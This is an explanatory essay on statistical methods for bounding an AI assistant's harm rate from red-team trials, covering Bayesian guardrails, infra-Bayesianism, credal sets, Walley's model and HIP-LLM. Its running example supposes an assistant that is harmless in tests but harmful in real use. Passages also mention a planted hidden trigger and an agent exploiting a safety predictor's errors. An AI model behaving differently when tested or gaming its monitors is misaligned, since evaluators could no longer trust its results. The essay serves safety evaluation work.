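Suppose the evaluator considers five hypotheses. In four of them, the assistant has the same harm rate in tests and in use: zero, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. In the fifth, the hidden failure, the assistant is harmless in tests, but in use it gives a harmful reply to half of all misuse requests. The table ranks the hypotheses by their posteriors after 3,000 clean trials. The last column shows each posterior divided by the sum of the posteriors down to and including that row. The evaluator compares this ratio with α.

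| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of a clean result | Posterior | Number to compare with α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never harmful | 0.50 | 100% | 0.709 | 1 |
| Harmful once in 10,000 trials | 0.20 | 74% | 0.210 | 0.229 |
| Hidden failure | 0.05 | 100% | 0.071 | 0.072 |
| Harmful once in 1,000 trials | 0.15 | 5% | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Harmful once in 100 trials | 0.10 | About 1 in 12 trillion | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

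The clean result raised the probability of the hidden failure from 5 to 7.1 percent because it lowered the probability of some other hypotheses. With α at 0.1, the evaluator keeps only the top two rows and reports a worst case of 1 in 10,000, which meets her requirement. With α at 0.05, she also keeps the hidden failure and reports a worst case of 50 percent, which is 5,000 times higher with the same data and priors. The average harm rate, weighted by the posteriors, is about 3.5 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the hidden failure.

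More clean trials don't resolve this. With α at 0.1, the hidden failure can never enter the set, because its posterior approaches 9.1 percent but never exceeds it. With α at 0.08, the evaluator would report a worst case of 1 in 10,000 after 3,000 clean trials but 50 percent after 10,000. The extra clean trials make the 1-in-10,000 hypothesis less likely, and part of the probability it loses goes to the hidden failure, which then enters the set.

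### Where the cut-off comes from

The evaluator can't determine α from the data, because the guarantee depends on the prior of the true hypothesis and she doesn't know which hypothesis is true. She can instead choose the lowest prior she is unwilling to ignore and set α below that prior times the chance of error she accepts. If she wants 95 percent confidence even if the hidden failure, with its prior of 0.05, is true, α must be below 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The worst case is then 50 percent.

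Neither of the cut-offs compared above gives a 95 percent guarantee, whichever hypothesis is true. For that guarantee, the true hypothesis would need a prior above 200 percent with α at 0.1, or above 100 percent with α at 0.05, and no prior can exceed 100 percent. The guarantee is only a lower limit, so the method may do better in practice. But if the hidden-failure hypothesis is true, a cut-off of 0.1 gives the wrong answer every time.

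Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that needs no cut-off. This bound is the largest product of posterior and harm, divided by δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. If δ is 0.05 and the hidden-failure hypothesis is true, the bound is 0.035 / 0.0025, or about 14, which is vacuous because a harm rate can't exceed 1.

Which hypotheses are dropped also depends on how the evaluator divides them up. She might replace the hidden failure with five versions, such as one for encoded requests and one for requests in the past tense, each with a prior of 1 percent. Each would have a posterior of about 1.4 percent. A cut-off of 0.05 would now drop all five, though together they are as probable as before. The theorem requires an α below 0.0005 for a prior of 1 percent, so an evaluator who splits her hypotheses but keeps the old cut-off loses the theorem's protection.

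To report a worst case of 1 in 10,000 with α just under 0.0025, she would need two further kinds of evidence. About 4,600 clean trials in total would remove the hypothesis that the model is harmful once in 1,000 trials. No number of further test trials would remove the hidden-failure hypothesis, so she needs other evidence that shifts the odds against it by a factor of about 32. If the monitoring is reliable, six harmless replies to misuse requests drawn at random from live traffic would be enough, because they would have only a 1 in 64 chance of occurring under that hypothesis. She would need about 350 such replies if the hidden failure affected 1 percent of misuse requests in use instead of half.

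### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated *bandit*, a slot machine with several arms that pay different amounts. Each of its 10 arms was described by a list of ten zeros and ones. An arm's average reward was the number of places where both its list and a hidden list had a one. The agent knew the arms' lists but had to infer the hidden one from its rewards. It started by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The researchers set this threshold near the best arm's average reward, so seeking high rewards also risked an explosion.

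An episode lasted up to 25 steps. Before each step, a guardrail estimated the probability that each arm would cause an explosion and blocked any arm whose probability exceeded a limit. If it blocked every arm, the episode ended. Over 10,000 episodes, the researchers compared guardrails based on Propositions 3.3 and 4.5 with one that used the posterior average and one that used the true hidden list.

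With α close to 1, the guardrail from Proposition 4.5 rarely blocked anything and the agent died often. Rewards were usually higher as a result, but under the loosest limit so many episodes ended early that rewards began to fall. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so both deaths and rewards were low. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The guardrail from Proposition 3.3 was about as conservative as the Proposition 4.5 guardrail with a low α, though the experiment violated its assumptions of independent data and distinct hypotheses.

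Even the cheating guardrail failed to prevent deaths when it allowed up to a 10 percent risk per action. If every action carried a 10 percent risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be about 93 percent.

The researchers then checked how often the reported worst case was at least as high as the true probability of an explosion. Each hidden list had a prior of 1 in 1,024, so a 95 percent guarantee would require an α below about 1 in 20,000. With much larger values, the worst case was still high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees. But this good overall result came from the less dangerous actions, and when the true probability of an explosion was 50 percent, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. An evaluator who tested a cut-off on models with known harm rates could likewise choose one that underestimates the risk from dangerous models, if most of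 the tested models were safe.

### Overcaution and intractable posteriors

With a small α, the evaluator would report the same 50 percent for every model that passed her test, because the hidden-failure hypothesis fits all of their results. A rule that rejects good and bad models alike doesn't help a developer decide which to release. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, because a simple theory might fit an arbitrarily large dataset and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They don't yet have a limit on how much this would hamper an agent. One approach they suggest is to have a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour for the agent.

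Overcaution does more harm in a release decision than in a guardrail. An agent that can't take one action may be able to take another, whereas a developer who can't release a model loses all of its benefits. The worst case is more useful for choosing the next test than as a final verdict, because it identifies the hypothesis responsible for the high number. In the running example, that is the hidden failure, so the evaluator should look for evidence from real use before she runs more of the same trials.

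Computing the posteriors is also difficult. The evaluator can do it for five hypotheses with a calculator, but a realistic list would have to cover every way the assistant might respond to every kind of request. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posteriors, but finding the set defined by α is much harder than estimating them. A guardrail would also have to find the most cautious theory in the set each time it checked an action. Bengio and colleagues hope to work with partial theories, much as people can describe what could go wrong without describing the whole world. They leave open how to correct for the network's errors, which an agent might learn to exploit.

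The five hypotheses avoid this difficulty by leaving out almost everything the assistant might do. The evaluator can calculate their posteriors exactly, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the choice of hypotheses.

### When the truth is not on the list

Every guarantee so far assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list with a prior above zero. Learning theorists call this *realizability*, or say that the prior has a "grain of truth". *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example of what can go wrong without it. An observer assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and estimates it from the flips so far. If heads and tails alternate, the estimate settles at one half, which is a reasonable approximation. But suppose the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the observer gives a probability of about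 two-thirds to the side that will not appear at all in the next run, and more data never correct this.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that even without realizability, a Bayesian's predictions can be worse than those of any hypothesis on the list by only a limited amount, which depends on that hypothesis's prior. But existing proofs that an agent will act well assume realizability. A limit on prediction errors is little help to the evaluator, because she only checks predictions about test replies, and the hypothesis that the assistant is never harmful predicts those perfectly whether or not it is true.

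Adding more hypotheses can't fully solve the problem. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that a learner can't specify a hypothesis more complex than itself, while the real world contains the learner and much else. A commenter objected that learners don't always need to simulate what they learn about. A learner that knows a hard-to-compute function is one of two candidates may be able to tell which with one well-chosen question. The reply was that such cases are contrived, since nobody can specify a learnable list that contains an exact description of the universe. The objection still has some value for an evaluator, who can rule out a particular failure without reproducing the assistant's computations, but only if she has thought of that failure.

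### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor developed *infra-Bayesianism* to deal with this problem. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* proposes hypotheses that describe only some properties of the world. For example, a hypothesis about a sequence of bits might say that every other bit is 0 and leave the rest open. Such a hypothesis is represented by a set of probability distributions that all have the stated property. The agent assumes that an adversary nicknamed "Murphy" selects the worst distribution in the set, and it chooses the plan that does best against this adversary.

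The evaluator could hypothesize that, on at least 99 percent of misuse requests in use, the assistant is harmful no more than once in 10,000 times. This leaves the other 1 percent open, so the worst case, as with the untested requests earlier, is that the assistant is harmful on all of them, for an overall harm rate of about 1.01 percent. This bound covers failures nobody has imagined, provided they affect no more than 1 percent of requests. The hidden failure in the five-hypothesis example affects half of all requests, so it would push the harm rate above this bound.

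*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary uncertainty, where an agent has reason to assign probabilities, from *Knightian* uncertainty, where it doesn't. Infra-Bayesian agents average over the first and take the worst case over the second. Suppose the evaluator is 90 percent sure that the limit of 1 in 10,000 holds for all requests, and gives 10 percent to the hypothesis that it holds for only 99 percent of them. The average of the two worst cases, weighted by those probabilities, is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1.01%, or 0.11 percent. If she can't justify the probabilities, she has to use the higher worst case, 1.01 percent.

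The reason for caution is clearest when someone else chooses the question. In an example from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a player can bet on the answer to one of two yes-or-no questions, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks the bet favours him and accepts. But a powerful predictor picks the question, and it picks one Bob will get wrong whenever it can. Bob wins only if he would have been right on both, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, allows for every way the predictor might choose, and refuses to bet. Attackers also choose their requests, so the harm rate on the requests they send can be far higher than the average over a fixed mix.

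Learning from results is more complicated for an infra-Bayesian than for a Bayesian. Diffractor and Vanessa describe a game in which a player sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one version, the player wins 1 point for matching the coin. In the other, the player gets half a point whenever the coin lands tails, but after heads wins 1 point only by saying "tails". A player who doesn't know which version is in play can guarantee an average of half a point by always saying "tails". Saying "heads" after heads guarantees at most a quarter. But once the coin has landed heads, the worst case for either answer is zero, so the player seems to have no reason to follow the original plan. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this problem by keeping a record of what the player would have earned if the coin had landed tails.

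Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proves that an algorithm can learn in settings like this. One example is a doctor who adjusts a patient's treatment every month. The doctor knows roughly how two symptoms depend on the treatment, apart from some unknown facts about the patient, but can't predict a third. The algorithm gradually learns the predictable part and plans for the worst case on the third symptom. Kosoy measures its shortfall against the best result that anyone could guarantee in the worst case. Over *N* months, the total shortfall grows roughly with √N, so the monthly average shrinks towards zero. In exchange, Kosoy accepts a weaker standard of success, since the best guaranteed result may be well below what the best treatment would achieve.

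The evaluator can't rely on this result for a release decision, because she gets no information about untested requests before release, whereas the doctor sees all three symptoms every month. Her partial hypothesis must also be true, even though it rules out less than a full one. The less it rules out, the more likely it is to be true and the weaker the bound it gives, and a hypothesis that rules out nothing gives a bound of 100 percent.

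The practical tools are also at an early stage. Aryal and colleagues describe their agent as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It had a lower worst-case shortfall than classical agents in an environment with Knightian uncertainty. However, it handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no state carried over between decisions.

### Using one cautious predictor

Bengio later moved away from searching for the worst theory. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), he, Richardson and colleagues propose training a single predictor to approximate the posterior over statements about the world. They call it disinterested because its training never rewards it for the consequences of its predictions. A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much an output would raise the probability of harm compared with withholding it, and blocks the output if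 the increase is too large.

The evaluator could do the equivalent by reporting the posterior average of 3.5 percent, which is 35 times her limit of 1 in 1,000. This average doesn't jump when a hypothesis crosses a cut-off. If she halved the prior of the hidden failure to 2.5 percent, the average would fall to about 1.8 percent. To get below her limit, she would have to reduce the posterior of the hidden failure to about 0.2 percent. But an average no longer guarantees an upper limit on the true harm rate, which in this example could still be 50 percent.

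The 2026 paper includes a condition called *epistemic caution*, which concerns cases where the predictor is much more confident than the posterior justifies. At one setting, the predictor fails if it assigns a probability below 1 percent when the true posterior is above 2 percent. Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become rare with enough training, assuming the predictor converges to the posterior.

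Bengio and colleagues still require one of the hypotheses to be the true model. They argue that the predictor can express hypotheses in ordinary language, mathematics and computer code of any length, and that this covers every known scientific model. Infra-Bayesians would reply that a learner may never be able to compute with the true model, even if someone could in principle write it down. The safety result also depends on the posterior. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant dangers, and the evaluator's 3,000 clean trials contain no information about the hidden failure.

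The paper's main theorem is about a different risk, that training will produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way. It bounds the probability of this by the product of two numbers: the largest share, before training, of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error, and the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, because a dangerous predictor would have to make many matching mistakes and nothing in its training rewards them. They acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly in practice.

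They suggest using red teaming to check the first number. If testers found many dangerous predictors with similar training errors, they would disprove the claim that such predictors are rare. If they found none, the claim would still need support from a structural argument or carefully calibrated sampling.

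## Reasoning with a set of probabilities

The evaluator's posterior average of 3.5 percent depends on her 5 percent prior for the hidden failure, the hypothesis that the assistant is harmful only in use. She has no good reason to choose 5 percent rather than 2 or 15. She can't settle the choice with her trials, and she has no record of how many comparable assistants had such a failure. If she is willing to say only that the prior lies between 1 and 20 percent, she can use that whole range in her calculations.

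### Why an evaluator might refuse to name one prior

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. One is known to be fair, and about half of its last hundred tosses came up heads. Nobody has tossed the other or knows whether it is biased. A person who must give one number will probably say 50 percent for heads in both cases, although she has a lot of evidence for the first answer and none for the second. With a set of probabilities, she can answer 50 percent for the first coin and anything from 0 to 100 percent for the second. According to the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the philosopher Isaac Levi held that a person can see her own beliefs clearly and still judge that an exact number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary".

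A traditional rule for such cases, the principle of indifference, gives every possibility the same probability, so the answer depends on how someone lists the possibilities. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* gives the example of an urn containing marbles of unknown colours. The probability of drawing a black marble is 1/2 if the list is "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if it is the eleven basic colour words in English. The evaluator would have the same problem. Hidden failure would get 50 percent if she listed it as one possibility alongside a safe model, but 83 percent in total if she split it into five kinds.

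Defenders of single priors reply that the amount of evidence is reflected in how easily a probability changes. One more coin toss hardly affects a belief based on a hundred tosses, but it can shift a belief based on none. This is true, but a reader who sees only "5 percent" in an evaluator's report can't tell how much evidence supports it.

### Credal sets, lower and upper probabilities

Levi called a set of probability distributions that represents someone's beliefs a *credal set*. People often picture it as a committee in which each member holds one of the distributions, all of them compatible with the evidence. The *lower probability* of a claim is the smallest probability that any member gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. If the upper probability of a hidden failure is 20 percent, the lower probability that there is none is 80 percent.

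The evaluator can also read the two bounds as betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the assistant meets its requirement. The lower probability is the most she would pay for the ticket, and the upper probability is the least she would accept to sell one. Between those prices she does neither. With a single prior the two prices are equal, so she would always be willing to either buy or sell.

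Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) apply the same definitions to language models in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*. They fine-tune several versions of a model on the same data and treat the versions' predictions as a credal set. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every alternative. They use this rule to decide when a model should answer a question, not to test its safety, but one of their results applies to any credal set: adding a member can widen the interval but never narrow it. An evaluator who adds her colleagues' priors to her own should therefore expect a less definite conclusion.

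### Updating each member separately

To update a credal set, the evaluator applies Bayes' rule to each member and collects the posteriors. In the running example, suppose she lets the prior for the hidden failure vary from 1 to 20 percent and keeps the other four hypotheses in their original proportions. The table shows the results after 3,000 clean trials for the two ends of the range and for her original prior.

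| Prior for the hidden failure | Posterior for the hidden failure | Probability that the assistant meets the requirement, before → after | Average harm rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 73% → 97% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 7.1% | 70% → 92% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 27% | 59% → 73% | 13% |

After the test, the lower probability that the assistant meets the requirement is 73 percent and the upper probability is 97 percent. Every probability in the set has risen, but the gap between the lowest and highest has grown from 14 to 25 percentage points. More clean trials would not narrow the gap, because they can't rule out the hidden failure. Even with unlimited clean trials, the interval would run from 68 to 98 percent.

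By contrast, six harmless replies to misuse requests drawn at random from live traffic would cut the odds of the hidden failure by a factor of 64 for every member of the set. The interval would then run from about 98.3 to 98.8 percent, and the evaluator's choice of prior would hardly matter. A wide interval can thus show her where to look for better evidence, which a single average of 3.5 percent does not.

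### Walley's imprecise beta model

Five hypotheses are too few to describe a harm rate, which can take any value between 0 and 1. The usual prior for such a rate is a beta distribution. Two numbers specify it: its mean *t*, which is the harm rate the evaluator expects before the test, and its strength *s*. The prior has the same effect as *s* imaginary trials, of which a share *t* were harmful. After *n* real trials with *a* harmful replies, the expected harm rate is

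(a + st) / (n + s)

Walley, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, proposed a way to draw conclusions from counts without prior information. He fixed the strength *s* but let the mean take every value between 0 and 1. Before the test, the expected harm rate could therefore be anything from 0 to 100 percent, which is vacuous, as it should be for someone who claims to know nothing. After a clean result, *a* is zero and the bounds are

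0 ≤ expected harm rate ≤ s / (n + s)

With *s* = 2 and 3,000 clean trials, the upper end is 2/3,002, or 0.067 percent. It comes from the most pessimistic members of the set, under which nearly all the imaginary trials were harmful.

The evaluator also wants an upper limit on the harm rate that she can be 95 percent sure of. For the most pessimistic members of the set, the posterior approaches a beta distribution with parameters *s* and *n*, and the limit is the 95th percentile of that distribution. The table gives the results for three strengths.

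| Strength *s* | Highest expected harm rate | Upper 95% limit | Probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 | Clean trials needed to bring the limit below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033% | 0.0998% | 95–100% | 2,995 |
| 2 | 0.067% | 0.158% | 80–100% | About 4,740 |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.52% | 0.1–100% | About 15,700 |

With *s* = 1, the limit is exactly the zero-failure bound. On its own, that bound described only how often a method errs. Here it also means that, under every prior in the set, there is at least a 95 percent probability that this assistant's harm rate is below 0.0998 percent. With *s* = 2, the limit is the one the classical method would give after one failure in 3,001 trials, and the evaluator can no longer claim a rate below 1 in 1,000.

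The choice of *s* affects predictions just as much. With *s* = 1, the lowest probability that the next 3,000 trials will also be clean is 50 percent, the same figure Littlewood and Strigini gave for an observer with no prior knowledge. With *s* = 2, it is 25 percent.

Walley's model also works with more than two outcomes, where it is called the imprecise Dirichlet model. This helps with the problem of how to divide up the possibilities. Suppose an evaluator scores replies as harmful or harmless and uses a single uniform prior. After 3,000 clean trials, her probability that the next reply will be harmful is 1/3,002. If she divides harmful replies into mild and severe ones, a uniform prior over the three outcomes gives 2/3,003, about twice as high on the same evidence. In Walley's model, the upper probability of a harmful reply is *s*/(n + s) however many grades of harm she distinguishes. *The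 Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) lists this as one of several properties that no single standard prior combines.

### What could justify a choice of s

A clean result doesn't help the evaluator choose *s*, so she has to argue for a value before she sees the results. As *s* approaches zero, the expected harm rate after a clean result approaches zero too, even if the test had only one trial, so a very small value is not neutral. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) makes the general point that such a prior rules out any outcome that has not already occurred, which is a very strong assumption. With a very large value, the interval stays close to vacuous however long she tests. Bernard describes the two extremes as learning too quickly and never learning anything.

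One argument for a particular value of *s* is that the set should include the priors statisticians commonly use to represent ignorance. For a rate with two outcomes, *s* = 1 includes Jeffreys' prior and *s* = 2 includes the uniform prior. If an evaluator chooses *s* = 2, her interval will contain the estimate of a colleague who favours the uniform prior.

Reliability engineers have also tried to elicit *s* from experts. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, studied systems with several backup components that might all fail together. Their worked example has 36 recorded failures, of which 35 involved one component, one involved two and none involved all four. The estimated share of failures that involve all four components is about 0.1 percent under one published prior and 2.5 percent under a uniform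 prior. Troffaes and colleagues found this variation "somewhat alarming" and used a set of priors instead, with *s* between 1 and 10.

An evaluator can estimate *s* by asking an expert how many clean trials it would take to halve the expert's estimate of the harm rate. This works because the formula gives the prior and the data equal weight when the number of trials equals *s*, so a clean result of that size halves the expected harm rate. An expert who suspects that developers trained the assistant on similar prompts might say 50 or 500, and the evaluator would then need a far longer test than the table indicates.

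She could also use prior knowledge to limit the mean, but this can backfire. Suppose she keeps *s* = 2 and assumes that the expected harm rate before testing was at most 1 percent. After 3,000 clean trials, the highest expected rate is 0.0007 percent, a hundredth of what it would be without the assumption. This happens because a beta prior with a mean of 1 percent and a strength of 2 puts most of its probability extremely close to zero. Even under the most pessimistic prior in this set, the assistant had an 89 percent probability of meeting the requirement before any testing. The beta shape is also an assumption, and robust Bayesian analysis relaxes it with contaminated priors and conservative methods.

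The statistical model doesn't help with kinds of request she never tested. For these, *n* is zero, so the upper end is *s*/*s*, or 100 percent, whatever value of *s* she chooses. To get a lower figure, she has to assume that results on some kinds of request carry information about others.

### HIP-LLM: combining results across kinds of task

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, make that assumption explicit. Their method, HIP-LLM, estimates how reliably a language model completes tasks for a particular group of users. It has five steps:

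1. Divide the tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. Count the successes in each subdomain.
2. Assume that the success rates within a domain come from a shared beta distribution. Its mean, *μ*, is the typical success rate in the domain, and its strength, *ν*, controls how closely the subdomains cluster around it. A subdomain with few results then borrows information from its neighbours. Different domains share no information.
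3. Put priors on *μ* and *ν*. These priors have four parameters, and the assessor gives each one an interval instead of a single value.
4. Average the success rates using weights for how often users bring each kind of task, first within domains and then across them.
5. Repeat the calculation for many combinations of parameters from the intervals. Report the lowest and highest posterior probability at each possible success rate. These two curves form the *posterior envelope*.

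The third step can let in priors that the assessor meant to exclude. In one example, an assessor thinks that a model's success rate in a domain is between 80 and 90 percent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues translate this into one parameter between 8 and 18 and another between 2 and 4, where the expected rate is the first divided by their sum. But the method allows the parameters to vary independently, and the combination of 8 and 4 gives an expected rate of 67 percent. The fifth step may make the envelope somewhat too narrow, because the experiments used 160 combinations per domain and a sample like this can miss the most extreme ones.

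Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on two sets of programming problems (MBPP and DS-1000) and two of reading comprehension questions (BoolQ and RACE-H). The usage weights greatly changed the average scores of some models. GPT-4o answered 91 percent of BoolQ questions correctly but only 55 percent of RACE-H questions. Its average over the two falls from 87 to 59 percent if the share of RACE-H questions rises from 10 to 90 percent. Sonnet 4.5 scored 90 and 84 percent, so the same change lowers its average only from 89 to 85 percent.

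They also report that each of the four models had an expected 80 to 87 percent chance of getting its next task right. At 87 percent, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is about 25 percent. But the reported range is hard to reconcile with the other results, because weighting GPT-4o's accuracies by the stated usage gives an average of about 68 percent.

A simulation compared HIP-LLM with other methods on a model whose true success rate was 58.6 percent. The table shows the estimates from 1,900 simulated tasks when every method had the correct usage weights. HiBayES is an earlier method that also shares information between subdomains but uses a single prior.

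| Method | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate beta models with uniform priors | 57.8% | 54.9–60.6% |
| Separate beta models with priors centred on the true rates | 58.0% | 55.4–60.4% |
| HiBayES | 57.5% | 54.6–60.1% |
| HIP-LLM | 57.4–58.2% | 54.5–61.0% |

HIP-LLM gave the widest interval, but all four intervals contained the true rate, even when the usage weights were wrong. This comparison therefore doesn't show that the extra width was necessary. With ten times as many tasks, the choice of prior should matter little, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that it has little effect. Some of their figures for that case must be wrong, though, because two of the three ranges they report for HIP-LLM's median lie entirely outside its 90 percent interval.

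### What would have to change for red-team data

HIP-LLM measures reliability on independent tasks, each in a fresh session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues distinguish reliability from safety, which concerns failures with unacceptable consequences, and from security, which concerns deliberate attacks. A model could be reliable and still unsafe if its rare failures were catastrophic.

An evaluator could adapt HIP-LLM's structure by treating families of attacks as subdomains and harmful replies as failures. She would have to count each adaptive campaign as one trial. She would also have to add a model of the judge's mistakes, because HIP-LLM treats the scores as correct.

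The usage weights are a bigger problem, because attackers can change what they send. Suppose the assistant complies with 1 percent of encoded requests and 0.01 percent of all others. If encoded requests make up 1 percent of misuse, the overall harm rate is about 0.02 percent. If attackers find out and all switch to encoding, the rate rises to 1 percent. The evaluator would therefore need a set of weights as well as a set of priors, including weights for the mixes of requests that attackers might move to.

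She should be equally careful about sharing information between families. Suppose her 3,000 clean requests came from 30 families and she wants to estimate the harm rate for an untested one. If all families behave identically, all 3,000 requests count as evidence about the new family, and with a prior strength of 2 its highest expected harm rate is 0.067 percent. If each family either always succeeds or always fails, she has only 30 observations, and the rate is 2/32, or about 6 percent. Her interval for *ν* has to include values close to those for the second case, because the hidden failures she worries about are exceptions to how the model usually behaves. Even the 6 percent figure assumes that the new family is a typical draw from the same population as the other 30.

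### Starting from total ignorance

A common objection to credal sets is that someone who starts with no opinion can never form one, a problem philosophers call *belief inertia*. Suppose the evaluator sets no limits on the prior probability of the hidden failure, so her set includes every value from 0 to 100 percent. Six harmless replies from live traffic divide the odds of the failure by 64. A prior of 50 percent falls to 1.5 percent, but a prior of 99.9 percent falls only to 94 percent. Because every possible posterior comes from some prior in her set, her interval still runs from 0 to 100 percent, and no amount of such evidence will change it.

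Walley accepted this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He regarded a vacuous set as a trivial model that nobody should expect to be useful, and recommended sets that are only close to vacuous. His beta model requires the evaluator to give up little. It is vacuous about the next reply, but its fixed strength keeps any prior in the set from outweighing more than a few real trials.

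Vallinder shows that the strength of the priors is what matters, so the evaluator has to limit it. Vallinder proves that it isn't enough to keep the prior mean within some range and require every prior to give some probability to every range of harm rates. The set would still contain, for example, a prior with a mean of 1 percent and the strength of 10 million trials. After 3,000 clean trials, its expected harm rate would be 0.9997 percent. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of the beta distribution's two parameters instead, but this fails for the same reason, since the ratio fixes only the mean.

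Vallinder's deeper argument is that evidence alone can't justify such a limit. Some philosophers favour credal sets because a single prior goes beyond the evidence. But if the evaluator may assume only what the evidence supports, then before she has any evidence her set must be vacuous about almost everything, and she will never learn. If she limits the set so that she can learn, she also goes beyond the evidence. James Joyce, a philosopher who defends credal sets, accepts that a person in complete ignorance about a coin can't learn from tossing it. An evaluator can't accept learning nothing from red-team data, so she must admit that *s* is partly a judgement. She still has an advantage over someone with a single prior, because her assumption is weaker and her colleagues can see what it is.

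An imperfect judge can bring belief inertia back. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) concerns quantities that nobody observes directly. If the evaluator sees only the judge's verdict, whether a reply is truly harmful is one of these quantities. With a perfect judge, one harmless reply refutes the hypothesis that every reply is harmful. But if the judge misses 5 percent of harmful replies, a clean result could, in principle, be 3,000 misses in a row. Walley's set contains priors that give this hypothesis so much probability that even 3,000 straight misses remain the most probable explanation. The highest expected harm rate therefore stays at 100 percent, however long the test. The evaluator can avoid this by excluding the most extreme priors. If she limits the prior mean to 99 percent and keeps *s* = 2, the highest expected rate falls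 to about 0.07 percent.

### When new evidence widens the interval

Evidence can also make a credal set less definite. Suppose a laboratory plants a hidden trigger in one of two copies of a model and tosses a fair coin to decide which copy the evaluator gets. Her probability that she has the one with the trigger is exactly 50 percent. She has a probe that always shows 1 for one copy and 0 for the other, but nobody recorded which number means "trigger". She thinks the probability that 1 means "trigger" is somewhere between 10 and 90 percent.

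If the probe shows 1, her probability that she has the trigger copy equals her probability that 1 means "trigger", so it runs from 10 to 90 percent. The interval is the same if the probe shows 0. Philosophers call this widening *dilation*. The philosopher Roger White considers it a sign that something is wrong with credal sets. The evaluator knows that her interval will be 10 to 90 percent whatever the probe shows, so it seems odd for her to hold exactly 50 percent before she sees the result.

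Defenders reply that each member of the committee is behaving sensibly. A member who is fairly sure that 1 means "trigger" should take a 1 as strong evidence of a trigger, and a member who is fairly sure of the opposite should take it as strong evidence against one. The two results also leave the evaluator with different beliefs, even though the intervals match. The members who think 1 means "trigger" suspect a trigger after a 1 but not after a 0. If she later finds the probe's manual, she can work out which copy she has, which she could not have done without the reading, so she should keep the full set and not just the interval.

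This reply makes dilation less mysterious but doesn't remove the practical difficulty. With a single prior, free information never makes a decision worse on average, and dilation undermines that guarantee. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine whether a different updating rule or a restriction on which sets are reasonable could avoid or reduce the problem. The width of an interval is a poor measure of how much evidence the evaluator has. If a new test widens the interval, she should find out which unknown the result depends on and investigate it next.

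### Where the edges come from

The range "between 1 and 20 percent" contains two exact numbers, though the evaluator refused to say "5 percent" because she couldn't justify a number that exact. A critic could ask why the range doesn't start at 0.9 percent or end at 21. She could answer with a set of possible ranges, but that set would have exact boundaries too. She could instead assign a probability to each prior in the range, but if she used those probabilities to average the priors, she would have a single prior again. The philosopher Jon Williamson concludes that she should have used one probability from the start.

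The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a model of belief, like a model in physics, should be only as detailed as its purpose requires. A physicist can ignore the moon's gravity when calculating a cannonball's path, but not when predicting the tides. A single prior is good enough when evidence is plentiful. The evaluator has so little evidence about hidden failures that she needs a set of priors, but a set of sets would add complexity without helping her decide anything.

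She can also check whether her conclusion depends on the exact endpoints of her set. After 3,000 clean trials, her average harm rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 whenever the prior for the hidden failure is above about 0.13 percent, so moving the lower endpoint from 1 percent to 0.9 or 0.5 doesn't change her conclusion. A colleague who thinks the assistant is safe enough would have to justify a prior no higher than about an eighth of the lowest one in her set.

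## Testing how far the answer depends on the prior

The evaluator's average harm rate exceeds her limit under every prior in her set, so she can conclude that it is over the limit without settling which prior is right. Robust Bayesian analysis makes this check systematic. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines it as "the study of the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". The analyst states a class of priors and reports the range of posterior probabilities across it.

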